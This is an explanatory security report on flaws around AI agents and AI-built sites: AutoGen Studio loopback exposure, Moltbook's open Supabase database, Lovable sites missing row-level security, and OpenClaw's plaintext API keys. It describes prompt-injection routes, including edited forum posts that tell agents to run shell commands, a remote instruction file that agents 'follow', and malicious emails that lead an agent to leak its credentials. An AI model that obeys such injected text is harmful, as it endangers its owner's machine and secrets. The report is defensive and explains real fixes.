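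Running the browser under a separate account keeps it away from the developer's files but doesn't stop it from connecting to AutoGen Studio, because all accounts on a computer share the same loopback address. AutoGen Studio would then run the attacker's command under its own account. A container normally has its own loopback address, so a page open in a browser inside the container reaches only that container when it connects to 127.0.0.1.

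| Arrangement | Can the agent's browser reach AutoGen Studio on loopback? | What could an attacker's command reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Both under the developer's account | Yes | Everything the developer can |
| Browser under a separate account | Yes | Everything the developer can |
| AutoGen Studio under a restricted account | Yes | Only what that account can |
| Both in the same container | Yes | Mainly the contents of the container |
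| Browser in its own container | Normally no | Nothing, if the connection fails |

The last arrangement protects best against this attack, but developers can undo it by accident. Container software usually has a setting that shares the computer's network with the container, and some products provide a special address for reaching the computer from inside the container. Any command that runs in a container can also access the folders the developer shares with it.

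Microsoft also advises users to make AutoGen Studio listen only on loopback and to block outside connections with a firewall, though neither step would have stopped AutoJack.

Another option is to run the browser on someone else's computer. Muralidharan (2026), in *Browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry is now GA*, announced managed browsers for agents in October, with a live view that lets a person watch and take control. A browser hosted elsewhere can't use 127.0.0.1 to reach a developer's laptop. But Microsoft's tool can work with private websites, so a company that connects it to internal services still has to require a login on each one.

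## Moltbook: a database without row-level security

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched on 28 January 2026 with a database that anyone on the internet could read and change. An attacker needed only a key that Moltbook published in its website's code, whereas attacks on local servers usually need a victim to open a hostile page. The key was meant to be public, but the database rules that should have limited its access were missing.

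### A forum for agents

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote and build up a score called karma, while the site's rules allow people only to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), a post for the identity company Okta, describes how they join. The user downloads a set of instruction files for the agent, and Moltbook then issues an API key that lets the agent post.

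Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site. He said he had a vision for the architecture and AI made it a reality. Programmers call this vibe coding. *Hacking Moltbook*, a post by Wiz, the cloud security company that investigated the database, quotes his statement in full.

### How a Supabase site controls access

Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, which runs on the open-source database Postgres. Web pages query a Supabase database directly through its Data API, so Postgres has to restrict what each visitor can see.

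Supabase controls database access in two steps, according to its developer guide *Row Level Security*. Grants determine whether a type of caller can perform an operation, such as reading or deleting, on a table at all. Policies then determine which rows the operation applies to. Callers who have not signed in get the role `anon`, and those who have get the role `authenticated`.

When Moltbook launched, Supabase's default settings gave both roles permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the `public` schema, which the Data API normally exposes. Row-level security was therefore the only control on a visitor's access to those tables.

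### Three agents, three states

Suppose a small site has a table called `agents`. Ana owns two of the agents and Ben owns one.

| name | owner_id | token |
|---|---|---|
| Fern | Ana | token-1 |
| Moss | Ana | token-2 |
| Reed | Ben | token-3 |

A visitor who has not signed in asks the Data API for every name and token in the table.

**Rules off.** The developer has created the table and done nothing else. Postgres leaves row-level security off unless someone turns it on.

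```sql
create table agents (
  name text primary key,
  owner_id uuid references auth.users,
  token text
);
```

The visitor gets all three rows, including the tokens. They can also rename Fern, delete Reed or add a fourth agent.

**Rules on, no policy.** The developer adds one line.

```sql
alter table agents enable row level security;
```

The same request now returns an empty list. Ana and Ben also get an empty list when they sign in, because Postgres lets a caller see only rows that a policy allows, and there are no policies yet.

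**An ownership policy.** The developer lets signed-in users read their own agents.

```sql
create policy "Owners can view their own agents"
on agents for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = owner_id );
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the signed-in user's ID. Postgres applies the last line as an extra condition on every read, so it returns only rows the caller owns.

| State | Anonymous visitor reads | Ana reads | Anonymous visitor can change rows? |
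|---|---|---|---|
| Rules off | Fern, Moss, Reed | Fern, Moss, Reed | Yes |
| Rules on, no policy | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Ownership policy | Nothing | Fern, Moss | No |

The policy lets Ana and Ben read from the table. They still can't change anything, because the policy covers only `select`, the SQL command for reading. Supabase recommends a separate policy for each operation. The anonymous visitor is still shut out by the single line in the previous step.

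Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who found the flaw independently of Wiz, said in 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* that Moltbook had either never enabled row-level security on its agents table or failed to configure any policies. Only the first explanation fits what he saw. If Moltbook had enabled row-level security without any policies, visitors would have got an empty list instead of everyone's keys. A policy that let everybody read the table could also have caused the leak, but Wiz found that row-level security was missing.

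O'Reilly said that two SQL statements would have protected the keys. That is partly right, but row-level security controls access to whole rows, not columns. Moltbook's agents table stored each agent's public details, such as its name and karma, in the same row as its secret key. If the web page read that table directly to show profiles, a policy that let visitors see the profiles would also have exposed the keys. The secrets should have been in a separate table with no public access. Postgres can also restrict access to individual columns.

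### Publishable keys and service keys

The API key in Moltbook's page was a publishable key, which belongs there. Supabase's *API keys* compares this type of key to one taped to a building's front door that opens only the lobby. Some reports treated the key's presence in the page as the mistake. Kirk writes that Moltbook "mistakenly included an API key" in code that any visitor could inspect.

Supabase also issues secret keys for servers. Many developers call them service keys, after the older `service_role` key that Supabase is phasing out by the end of 2026.

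| Key | Who can safely hold it | Database role | Does row-level security apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable, user not signed in | Anyone | `anon` | Yes |
| Publishable, user signed in | Anyone | `authenticated` | Yes |
| Secret (service) | Only the developer's own servers | `service_role` | No |

A service key in page code is a serious leak even if the row-level security policies are correct, because Postgres skips them for the service role. Supabase rejects requests with its newer secret keys if they appear to come from a browser. This helps developers notice the mistake early, but an attacker can still copy the key from the page and use it in another program.

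A developer who leaks a service key has to replace it, but replacing Moltbook's publishable key would not have helped, because the new key would also have appeared in the page.

### What Wiz found

Gal Nagli and colleagues at Wiz found the key within minutes of starting to browse the site. They used it to request a few rows from the agents table and got back the keys of some of Moltbook's most popular agents. When they requested tables that didn't exist, the error messages contained the names of real ones. They used these names and a second interface that described the database's structure to find about 4.75 million exposed records. Supabase restricted this kind of listing in March 2026.

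The records included:

- about 1.5 million agent keys, along with the codes that owners used to register and claim their agents
- email addresses, and the names and X handles of the agents' owners
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained other companies' API keys, including keys to OpenAI's services in plain text

Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. O'Reilly pointed out that the database included the key for an agent belonging to Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder with 1.9 million followers on X, so a fraudster could have promoted a cryptocurrency through that agent. To check the flaw, 404 Media changed O'Reilly's Moltbook account with his permission.

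404 Media's headline, that anyone could take control of any agent on the site, is true of the agents' Moltbook accounts. The agents themselves ran elsewhere, often on their owners' computers, and a Moltbook key did not let anyone log in there. But a thief could use the OpenAI keys straight away at the owner's expense.

The figure of 1.5 million may also include many test accounts. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, or 88 agents per person. But the site did not limit registrations, and Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his AI agent to register a million accounts. Neowin had earlier reported more than 400,000. If the full million was already in the database when Wiz counted, about two thirds of the exposed keys belonged to Nagli's test accounts, and the remaining agents averaged about 29 per owner.

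### How many email addresses were exposed

Published counts of the exposed email addresses differ. Reuters' *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* reports that more than 6,000 owners' addresses were exposed. Wiz gives 35,000 in its summary and later describes a table of 29,631 "additional" addresses from people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers.

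The 35,000 exposed email addresses probably include the 29,631 from sign-ups, which would make the total about 35,000 rather than nearly 65,000. Wiz doesn't show the sum, but 6,000 owners and 29,631 sign-ups come to about 35,600. The number of owners with an email address can be much smaller than 17,000 because owners claimed their agents through X, and some records probably had no address.

*Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* (Infosecurity Magazine) and *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys* (Salmon, 2026) both give a figure of about 30,000, which looks like a rounded count of the sign-up table alone. AIMultiple reports more than 25,000, which may be an early count because it cites a researcher's first public disclosure. Neowin's headline gives 20,000, which doesn't match any of the tables Wiz describes.

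### Three hours of repairs

O'Reilly had already been in touch with Schlicht about Moltbook's security. According to 404 Media, Schlicht told him to send whatever he had, because "I'm just going to give everything to AI". O'Reilly sent some instructions for the AI. A day passed without another reply, during which O'Reilly came across the open database. Wiz found the database separately and credits him in its post.

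Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and its timeline shows how the repair went.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook through a direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that anyone can read the agents table |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
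| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, including the one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The full repair took three hours and twelve minutes from the first message, on a Saturday night. 404 Media's article of 31 January describes the database as closed. That may have been true of the agents table but not yet of the rest, since Wiz was still finding open tables at 00:50 UTC on 1 February, which was still 31 January in the United States.

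Posts were harder to protect than private messages because everyone needed to be able to read them. A developer can close a table of messages to anonymous callers, but a table of posts needs a policy that allows reading and none that allows changes. Wiz tested write access by replacing the title and text of a live post with a short disclosure notice. After Moltbook blocked writing, Wiz could not restore the post, and Moltbook's team deleted it a few hours later.

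The tables found last show the drawback of closing only the ones somebody has reported. Moltbook could have closed all of them at once by revoking the anonymous role's grants on the whole schema or by turning off the Data API. Supabase notes in its review of 2025 that existing projects can turn off the API in their settings. Either step would have broken any part of the site that depended on direct access, but the team could then have reopened the public tables one at a time.

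Closing the database did not cancel any keys that someone had already copied, so Moltbook went offline for a while and reset every agent's key. It could not reset the OpenAI keys in the private messages, so their owners had to revoke them.

### Why write access matters more when agents are reading

Someone who can edit every post on a forum for people can spread lies or deface the site, but most readers would notice that something was wrong. An agent may treat the same text as an instruction. If an attacker edited a popular post to tell readers to run a command, an OpenClaw agent with shell access might run it on its owner's computer. Michael Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, told Salmon that this was "prompt injection at ecosystem scale".

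Moltbook's own instructions made this easier. A security audit on skills.sh, a directory of downloadable instructions for agents, warns that the Moltbook files tell an agent to fetch public posts, comments and messages and act on them. The programmer Simon Willison noticed another risk in a line telling agents to fetch a file from Moltbook's website at least four hours after their last visit "and follow it". Whoever controlled that file could have sent new instructions to every agent that obeyed the line.

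The database key could change posts, but Wiz did not show that it could change this file, which was on the website. Even without the flaw, anyone could have registered an account and published a malicious post for agents to read. With write access, an attacker could put the same text into thousands of existing posts at once, including popular posts from well-known accounts.

Restoring the posts would not necessarily have ended such an attack. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who warn that an agent can save harmless-looking fragments in its long-term memory and later combine them into a working instruction. The site's owner could delete the original text but not any copies in the agents' memories.

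The number of agents that would have obeyed is unknown and depends on the model, the permissions each owner had granted and whether the agent asked for approval before running commands. Wiz reports no malicious edits but notes that the open database casts doubt on all posts, votes and karma scores from that period.

### Storing tokens as hashes

Moltbook stored each agent's key in readable form. A server can recognise a key's holder while storing only a hash of the key, a fixed-length string that is easy to calculate from the key but impractical to reverse.

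```
when an agent registers:
    token = 32 bytes from a secure random generator, written as text
    send the token to the agent once
    store only the SHA-256 hash of the token

when an agent sends a request:
    calculate the SHA-256 hash of the token it presents
    look for an agent with that hash
    if there is none, refuse
```

Someone who copies a table of hashes can't use them to log in, because the server would hash the stolen value again and find no match. A fast hash like SHA-256 is enough for a long random token, but passwords need a deliberately slow one. Supabase similarly recommends that developers store the SHA-256 hash of a Supabase secret key, not the key itself, if they want a record of which key someone used.

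Hashing the exposed agent keys would have made them useless to someone who could only read the table. But an attacker who could also write to it could have replaced an agent's stored hash with the hash of a made-up token, then logged in with that token. Hashing couldn't have protected the OpenAI keys in messages either, because the agents receiving them had to be able to read them.

### Granting less

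If a developer grants each role only what it needs, one missing policy does less harm. The anonymous role on a site like Moltbook might need only to read posts and public profiles. Supabase's guide advises developers to revoke all of that role's grants on a table, then add back the necessary ones.

```sql
alter table posts enable row level security;
revoke all on table posts from anon, authenticated;
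grant select on table posts to anon, authenticated;

create policy "Anyone can read posts"
on posts for select
to anon, authenticated
using ( true );
```

With these lines in place, anyone could still read Moltbook's posts, but Wiz's change would have failed because it had neither a grant nor a policy allowing it, and either omission alone would have blocked it. New posts would have to go through the site's own server, which could check the agent's key first. The condition `true` allows every row, which is fine for public posts but would expose every key if applied to a table of keys.

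Some tables shouldn't be available through the Data API at all. Supabase's *Securing your API* suggests putting the tables that the API exposes in a separate schema and keeping internal tables elsewhere. Moltbook's list of site administrators would have been an obvious table to keep internal.

Kirk applies the same principle to the agents, arguing that they should get short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, issued on behalf of a real user, instead of permanent keys. The database leak would have done much less harm to an agent whose token expired after an hour.

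### Testing as an anonymous caller

An open table doesn't show in the page, so a test has to make the requests a stranger would make. Supabase's guide recommends a test file for every exposed table, covering reading, adding, changing and deleting as both the anonymous and the signed-in role. In outline:

```
for every table that the Data API exposes:
    as the administrator, add a sample row
    as an anonymous caller, try to read it
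    as an anonymous caller, try to add, change and delete rows
    as the administrator, check that the sample row is unchanged
    if the caller could do anything not on the list of public actions:
        fail the test
```

The sample row matters because an empty table returns an empty list whether or not it is protected. Checking the row again at the end matters because, when a policy hides a row from a caller who tries to change it, Postgres reports that it changed zero rows and raises no error. A test that expects an error would therefore fail on a safe table, and checking only that the command ran would let an open table pass.

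As with the routes in AutoGen Studio, the list of tables should come from the running system, so that it includes tables like Moltbook's sign-up list for an unreleased product. A second version of the test can send real requests to the live site with the publishable key and no login, which is roughly what Wiz did in a matter of minutes.

### Moltbook and Supabase later in 2026

In February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before posting, to keep people out. A person could get past it with a script that handed the puzzle to a language model. Meta bought the site on 10 March, as Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

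Meta, the new owner, put more emphasis on identity. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which the Meta executive Vishal Shah valued the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Five weeks earlier, Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak had told Reuters that Moltbook did not verify identity at all. New terms in March made users fully responsible for what their agents do and set a minimum age of 13, according to Digital Today. Moltbook also reportedly cancelled every agent's key again and required owners to verify themselves before getting a new one.

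By 6 June the site listed about 2.9 million agents and counted 206,839 of them (7%) as verified by a human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analysed posts and comments from about 185,000 active agents, far fewer than were registered. Verification makes it harder for one person to run a million accounts, but it does not stop anonymous callers from reading an unprotected table.

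Supabase later changed the default that had left row-level security as Moltbook's only protection. On 28 April 2026, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would no longer be available through the Data API until a developer granted access. It began applying this default to new projects in stages from 30 May and scheduled the change for 30 October for existing projects. Under the new default, the visitor in the three-agent example would get a permission error even with row-level security off.

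The announcement doesn't mention Moltbook, but the reason it gives fits the case. When Supabase started, a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security. Now AI agents create tables too, often with nobody checking. The new default doesn't change existing tables, which keep their old grants, so site owners still have to find any that lack rules. Researchers had already found many such tables on other sites built with AI tools.

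## Lovable: missing and faulty database rules across generated sites

Ten months before Moltbook launched, two researchers found open database endpoints on 170 websites built with Lovable, a service whose AI agent builds a site from a written description. Lovable replied that its customers are responsible for protecting their own data. It also added a security scan, but the researchers found that it only checked whether database rules existed, not whether they blocked unauthorized access. In 2026, larger scans found thousands of exposed databases, many of them behind sites built with AI tools.

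### Sites whose owners may never read the code

The owner of a small gym could ask Lovable for a page where members book classes. The agent writes the page and sets up the tables of members and bookings, and the owner can publish the result without reading any of it. Supabase reports that people create a million Lovable projects a week, and that Lovable automatically sets up a Supabase database for many of them. According to Sacra, Lovable has also offered a built-in backend for hosting, data storage and logins since September 2025, which gives the owner even less reason to look at the database.

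In a post listed on Backlist, Lovable says 80% of its builders have non-technical backgrounds. They are likely to test a site by using it, which won't reveal an open database table because the site still works normally.

One of Supabase's defaults also made it easier for people than for agents to create secure tables. Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757* that Supabase turned on row-level security for tables that a developer created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with SQL commands. An agent that wrote SQL had to add a line to turn on row-level security.

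### How the researchers scanned 1,645 sites

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing one of the page's database requests, Palmer could read the site's whole user table, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer (2025) recounts in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down.

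Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked whether other sites had the same flaw:

1. They took their sample from Launched, Lovable's showcase of customers' projects. They could get the full list because Launched's own database lacked row-level security.
2. A script opened each site's homepage and recorded the requests it made to outside services.
3. The script repeated each request, but asked for all the data instead of the part the page needed.

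Of the 1,645 projects, 170 (10.3%) returned data they should have protected, through 303 endpoints. The data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and API keys for services such as Google Maps and Gemini.

The true share could be higher or lower. The script looked only at homepages and never signed in, so it missed tables used only on other pages. Palmer doesn't say how many of the 1,645 sites had a database, and the share among those that did must be at least as high. But an automatic test can't always distinguish a leak from a table the owner meant to publish. Row-level security would not have fixed every case. Three of Palmer's six example endpoints are functions that return a key or token, and a function may need its own check on who is calling it.

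Palmer and Low worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable, so their criticism warrants careful reading. However, on 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir independently demonstrated the same flaw in public, extracting home addresses and the amounts people owed.

Palmer went back to Linkable on 24 May. The site now charged $2, and Palmer says a Lovable employee maintained it. Access seemed properly restricted for signed-in users, but a request without a login could read and write to the table. Palmer had not paid but was able to add a record marked as paid.

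### Lovable's reply and the dispute over responsibility

Lovable confirmed on 24 March that it had received the researchers' first email but, by Palmer's account, never answered it. It released its security scan on 24 April. The researchers published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757 on 29 May, after a 45-day notice period. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of 9,041 open-source applications, gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 (critical).

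NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* labels the vulnerability "Disputed" and notes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Lovable is disputing who is to blame, not the finding that strangers could read the tables.

Lovable has a point, because the customer decides what the site collects and who should see it, and can change the rules. By contrast, CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) describes a flaw in Adalo, another service for building apps without code, that only Adalo could fix. The flaw let a signed-in user retrieve the user data of any Adalo app, whatever the app's settings.

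But a customer who has never heard of row-level security can't be expected to notice that the agent left it out. If a Lovable employee's own site still had the flaw two months after the first report, a gym owner will probably not do better. Lovable also controls the agent that creates the tables and the button that publishes the site, so it can prevent the mistake for everyone at once. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* tells builders that they are responsible for what they build, but also argues that platforms must enforce row-level security when they set up a database. That division seems the most sensible, because customers have to decide who may see what, but the platform can keep every table closed until they do.

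The customer may still face the legal consequences. In *Lovable-Apps*, Cornelißen (2026) warns teams in Germany that exposed personal data can count as a breach under EU data protection law, and that they would have to report such a breach within 72 hours of learning about it.

### A rule that exists and a rule that is right

Suppose a Lovable-built shop has a table of three invoices, two for Ana and one for Ben. The developer has turned on row-level security, and both anonymous and signed-in callers have permission to read the table. Here are three policies the agent might write:

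```sql
-- Open: everyone can read every row
create policy "Read invoices" on invoices for select
using ( true );

-- Login only: any signed-in user can read every row
create policy "Read invoices" on invoices for select
to authenticated
using ( true );

-- Ownership: signed-in users can read their own rows
create policy "Read invoices" on invoices for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = customer_id );
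```

| Policy | Anonymous visitor reads | Ana reads | A stranger who registers reads | Does a scanner that looks for a policy object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | All three | All three | All three | No |
| Login only | Nothing | All three | All three | No |
| Ownership | Nothing | Her two | Nothing | No |

Palmer says Lovable's first scanner checked that a table had some policy, but not that the policy suited the application. All three would have passed, so the owner would have received a clean report even though anyone could read the shop's invoices.

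The login-only policy is harder to catch than the open one because the table looks closed to an anonymous caller. A stranger can still get access by creating an account, which many sites let anyone do.

Linkable had the opposite fault in May, with restrictions for signed-in users but not for anonymous ones. Postgres normally allows access to a row if any policy allows it, so someone fixing a table has to delete the old permissive policy as well as add a correct one.

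A login check can also work backwards. In February 2026, a researcher reported that a Lovable-built app for writing exam questions and managing grades had exposed more than 18,000 users' data. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* says that attackers without an account could change grades and delete accounts. According to Rentier Digital, the app's login check blocked legitimate users and let strangers in.

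A better test tries to use the data as several different people:

```
as the administrator, create accounts for Ana and Ben
as the administrator, add an invoice for Ana

as Ana, read the invoice
    if this fails, fail the test

as an anonymous caller, and then as Ben:
    try to read, change and delete Ana's invoice
    if any data comes back, fail the test

as the administrator, check that the invoice is unchanged
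```

Ben's attempt catches the login-only policy, and Ana's catches a backwards check. The developer still has to know what each table is for.

Row-level security also doesn't hide columns, so a correct policy on a table of public profiles can still expose email addresses (Abbi Labs, *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?*, 2026).

### Larger scans in 2026

The security company Symbiotic Security tested 1,072 sites that used Supabase and were built with Lovable, v0, Bolt.new, Replit or Windsurf. *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports flaws in 98% of them, but about half the flaws were low-severity or informational. The more useful figure is the 173 sites (16%) with a critical flaw, though not every critical flaw is a faulty database rule.

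In September, the security company UpGuard reported a much larger scan, whose method Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* summarises. UpGuard used two public lists of websites to find about 300,000 that used Supabase, then used each site's public key to request a table called "users". It could read tables in 16,326 databases, of which 9,104 held personal data. The readable databases amount to about 5% of the sites, but the scan could have missed sites that kept customer data in a table with another name.

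Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt on a study of Lovable only. Cornelißen reports that the company found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. On 24,664 of them (71%), the page sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. This is often harmless. A shop, for example, has to show its products to everyone. Entries on 7,403 sites contained email addresses, though some of those were public contact addresses or test data. But the researchers also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and over 200,000 forum chat messages, which nobody would publish on purpose.

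| Scan | Sites tested | What counted as a hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 in Lovable's showcase | Homepage request returned protected data | 170 (10%) |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 AI-built sites with Supabase | Any critical flaw | 173 (16%) |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites with Supabase | Database readable without login | 16,326 (5%) |
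| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable sites with Supabase | Email addresses visible without login | 7,403 (21%) |

Hyrax (2026) summarises another scan, in which the security company Escape checked 5,600 apps and found 175 cases of leaking personal data. Symbiotic Security, UpGuard, Crissy Field and Escape all sell security products or services, so they have a reason to publish large numbers. Their scans can also miss serious faults. RowShield says that its *Free Supabase Security Probe*, a similar tool, checks only what an anonymous visitor can see and can't tell whether a policy is always true, so it would miss the shop's login-only policy.

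Other apps were exposed because their owners had published something private, not because of a faulty database rule. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 public apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Some of the tools made apps public by default. Index.vn, citing Wired, reports that three of the companies complained of too little information or time to respond, but did not deny that the apps were public. In November, Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* described a similar sharing problem with more than 35,000 apps made with Grok Build.

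### Are AI-built sites worse than sites built by hand?

These scans don't allow a comparison between sites built with AI tools and sites people wrote themselves. Palmer and Low, Symbiotic Security and Crissy Field tested only sites built with AI tools. UpGuard's sample probably included both kinds, but its published totals don't separate them.

UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents for the exposed databases, according to Loupia (2026) in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that agents create 60% of new Supabase databases. But if agents had built 60% of the sites in the sample and 60% of the exposed ones, an AI-built site would be no more likely to leak than any other. To show a difference, UpGuard would have to sort both the exposed and the safe sites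 by how they were built, and preferably compare sites of similar age and purpose.

The scans show that the problem is common and that one person with a script can find thousands of cases. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency likewise concluded that an attacker could automate attacks on the Lovable flaw, in an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2025).

### What Lovable and Supabase changed

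Lovable's scanner has improved since April 2025. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the scanner used language models to look for problems and could fix them automatically. A language model can at least guess from a column named `passport_number` that a table shouldn't be public, which a simple search for policies can't do.

Lovable now has two scans, as Cornelißen describes. The quick scan runs whenever a user publishes a site and checks for missing access rules, among other things. The deep scan is more thorough, but the user has to start it. Lovable says neither guarantees complete security. Users who know the least about database rules probably won't start an optional scan, so running the deep scan automatically on any site that stores personal data would protect more of them.

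Supabase's dashboard has a Security Advisor that lists open tables. Supabase's *Aikido* offers customers an outside scanner that looks for exposed data using the public key. Owners can miss or ignore the warnings from both. The new default for tables is stronger because it works even if the owner does nothing. Abbi Labs confirms that it took effect on 30 October as planned.

The default can't correct a bad policy, though. If a page stops working because the agent forgot to grant access, the owner will ask the agent to fix it. The agent might then grant access to everyone and add a policy of `true`, which would make the site work again but leave it as exposed as before.

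### Has exposure fallen?

There is little sign of improvement so far. In May 2026 the researcher Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. Cornelißen concludes from Crissy Field's later results that little had changed overall. That is plausible, but Helm's and Crissy Field's samples are too different to show a trend. For the same reason, the drop from 10% in Palmer and Low's scan to 5% in UpGuard's doesn't show an improvement.

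It is also too early to judge Supabase's new default. Crissy Field's archived pages run from December 2025 to September 2026, and UpGuard published on 23 September, so both scans ended before the change reached existing projects. Some new projects already had the new default, but neither scan published separate figures for them. Repeating UpGuard's test in 2027, with separate totals for databases created before and after the change, would show how much the default helped.

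## OpenClaw's credential files: API keys in plain text and better ways to store them

In early 2026, OpenClaw saved its users' API keys as plain text in their home directories, so anyone who obtained the files had the keys. In February, the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied OpenClaw files from a user's computer. OpenClaw has since added safer ways to store keys, but users have to choose them, and each one stops only some attackers.

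### One key from setup to log file

At the start of February 2026, OpenClaw's setup program checked for a key to Anthropic's paid model service in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to programs, according to OpenClaw's *Onboarding Wizard Reference*. If it found none, it prompted the user to type one in, then saved it.

OpenClaw saved the API key in `auth-profiles.json`, a file in the agent's folder under `~/.openclaw`. OpenClaw's setup documentation from March confirms that keys were stored in plain text by default. OpenClaw's *Security* page from February recommended permissions that let only the user's account open `~/.openclaw`. But every program the user starts, including the agent, has that account's rights.

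OpenClaw's main configuration file could also hold keys, which users could delete through the control page. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach*, an audit from the week when the software was called Moltbot, found that a deleted key could survive in a backup. The software kept up to five earlier versions of the file and overwrote the oldest only once it had five. If a user rarely changed the settings after deleting a key, a readable copy could have remained for months. OX Security advised users to delete the backups by hand. Users also needed to revoke the key at the model service, in case somebody had already copied it.

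When OX Security reported its findings, Steinberger replied, "This is a tech preview. A hobby," and invited the researchers to contribute a fix. That is a fair answer from a volunteer with unfinished software. But OX Security estimated from download counts that 300,000 to 400,000 people were already using OpenClaw, and many of them had probably never thought about where their keys were stored.

While OpenClaw was running, it also held the key in memory to send with each request to the model service. Reading another program's memory takes more skill than copying a file, and the copy in memory disappears when the program stops.

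OpenClaw sent the API key in a request header, so the key didn't need to appear in the conversation with the model. But the agent could open its own credential files with its file and shell tools. If instructions in a malicious email led it to do so, the key became part of the conversation, which OpenClaw sent to the model service and saved in a transcript on disk. OpenClaw listed a request to paste the full contents of `~/.openclaw` as a warning sign, and told users that prompt injection "is not solved".

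A key could also end up in a log. A code change titled *redact sensitive data in OTEL log exports* made OpenClaw remove API keys, tokens and private keys from the logs it sends to outside monitoring services. Without that filter, a key in an error message could be sent to those services.

The gateway also sometimes sent secrets to its clients. Before version 2026.2.14, a client with read-only permission could get them by requesting the status of the agent's add-ons, according to OSV (2026). The gateway removed API keys from the configuration it sent to clients, but its filter missed two fields until version 2026.4.14, according to an April advisory in OSV (2026). An attacker who guessed a gateway's password in the ClawJacked attack may therefore have been able to read the API keys if the installed version had this fault.

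### The infostealer that Hudson Rock found

Hudson Rock published a list of the OpenClaw files that an infostealer had taken from one victim.

| File | Contents | Possible use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Email address, workspace path and gateway token | Log in to the gateway, if the attacker can reach it |
| `device.json` | The device's public and private keys | Sign messages as the victim's device |
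| `soul.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `MEMORY.md` | The agent's instructions and memories | Learn about the victim's work and private life |

Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer from 2018. It searched the computer for sensitive file types and certain directory names, and had no component specific to OpenClaw. The general search was enough because the files could be read without decryption.

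The evidence that attackers are actively hunting for OpenClaw's secrets is thin, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* concludes that they appear to be doing so. Hudson Rock gives `.openclaw` as an example of a directory name the malware searches for, so the malware's operators may have added it on purpose. But Hudson Rock also thinks the malware may have been looking for ordinary secrets and found the agent's files by accident.

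The published list doesn't include `auth-profiles.json`, where OpenClaw kept its model keys by default. A sweep that copied the whole directory would have taken that file, but Hudson Rock doesn't report that any model key was stolen. Its warning of a "total compromise" of the victim's identity came from its AI system's assessment of the files. Nobody reported that an attacker had used the files.

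### Add-on skills with the agent's access

Skills are written instructions, sometimes with code, that let OpenClaw's agent do new tasks such as managing a calendar. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warns in its threat model that skill code runs with the agent's permissions. A malicious skill that the user chose to install can therefore open the same credential files as the agent.

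SC Media reports that ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill registry, hosted more than 300 malicious skills that spread keyloggers and other malware. This total covers several kinds of attack, so far fewer skills may have read OpenClaw's own credential files. Auth0, which sells login services, describes this more direct theft in its post about ClawHavoc, a wave of malicious skills. The agent kept the tokens for services such as Gmail and GitHub in one file, and a compromised skill could send the GitHub token to an outside server.

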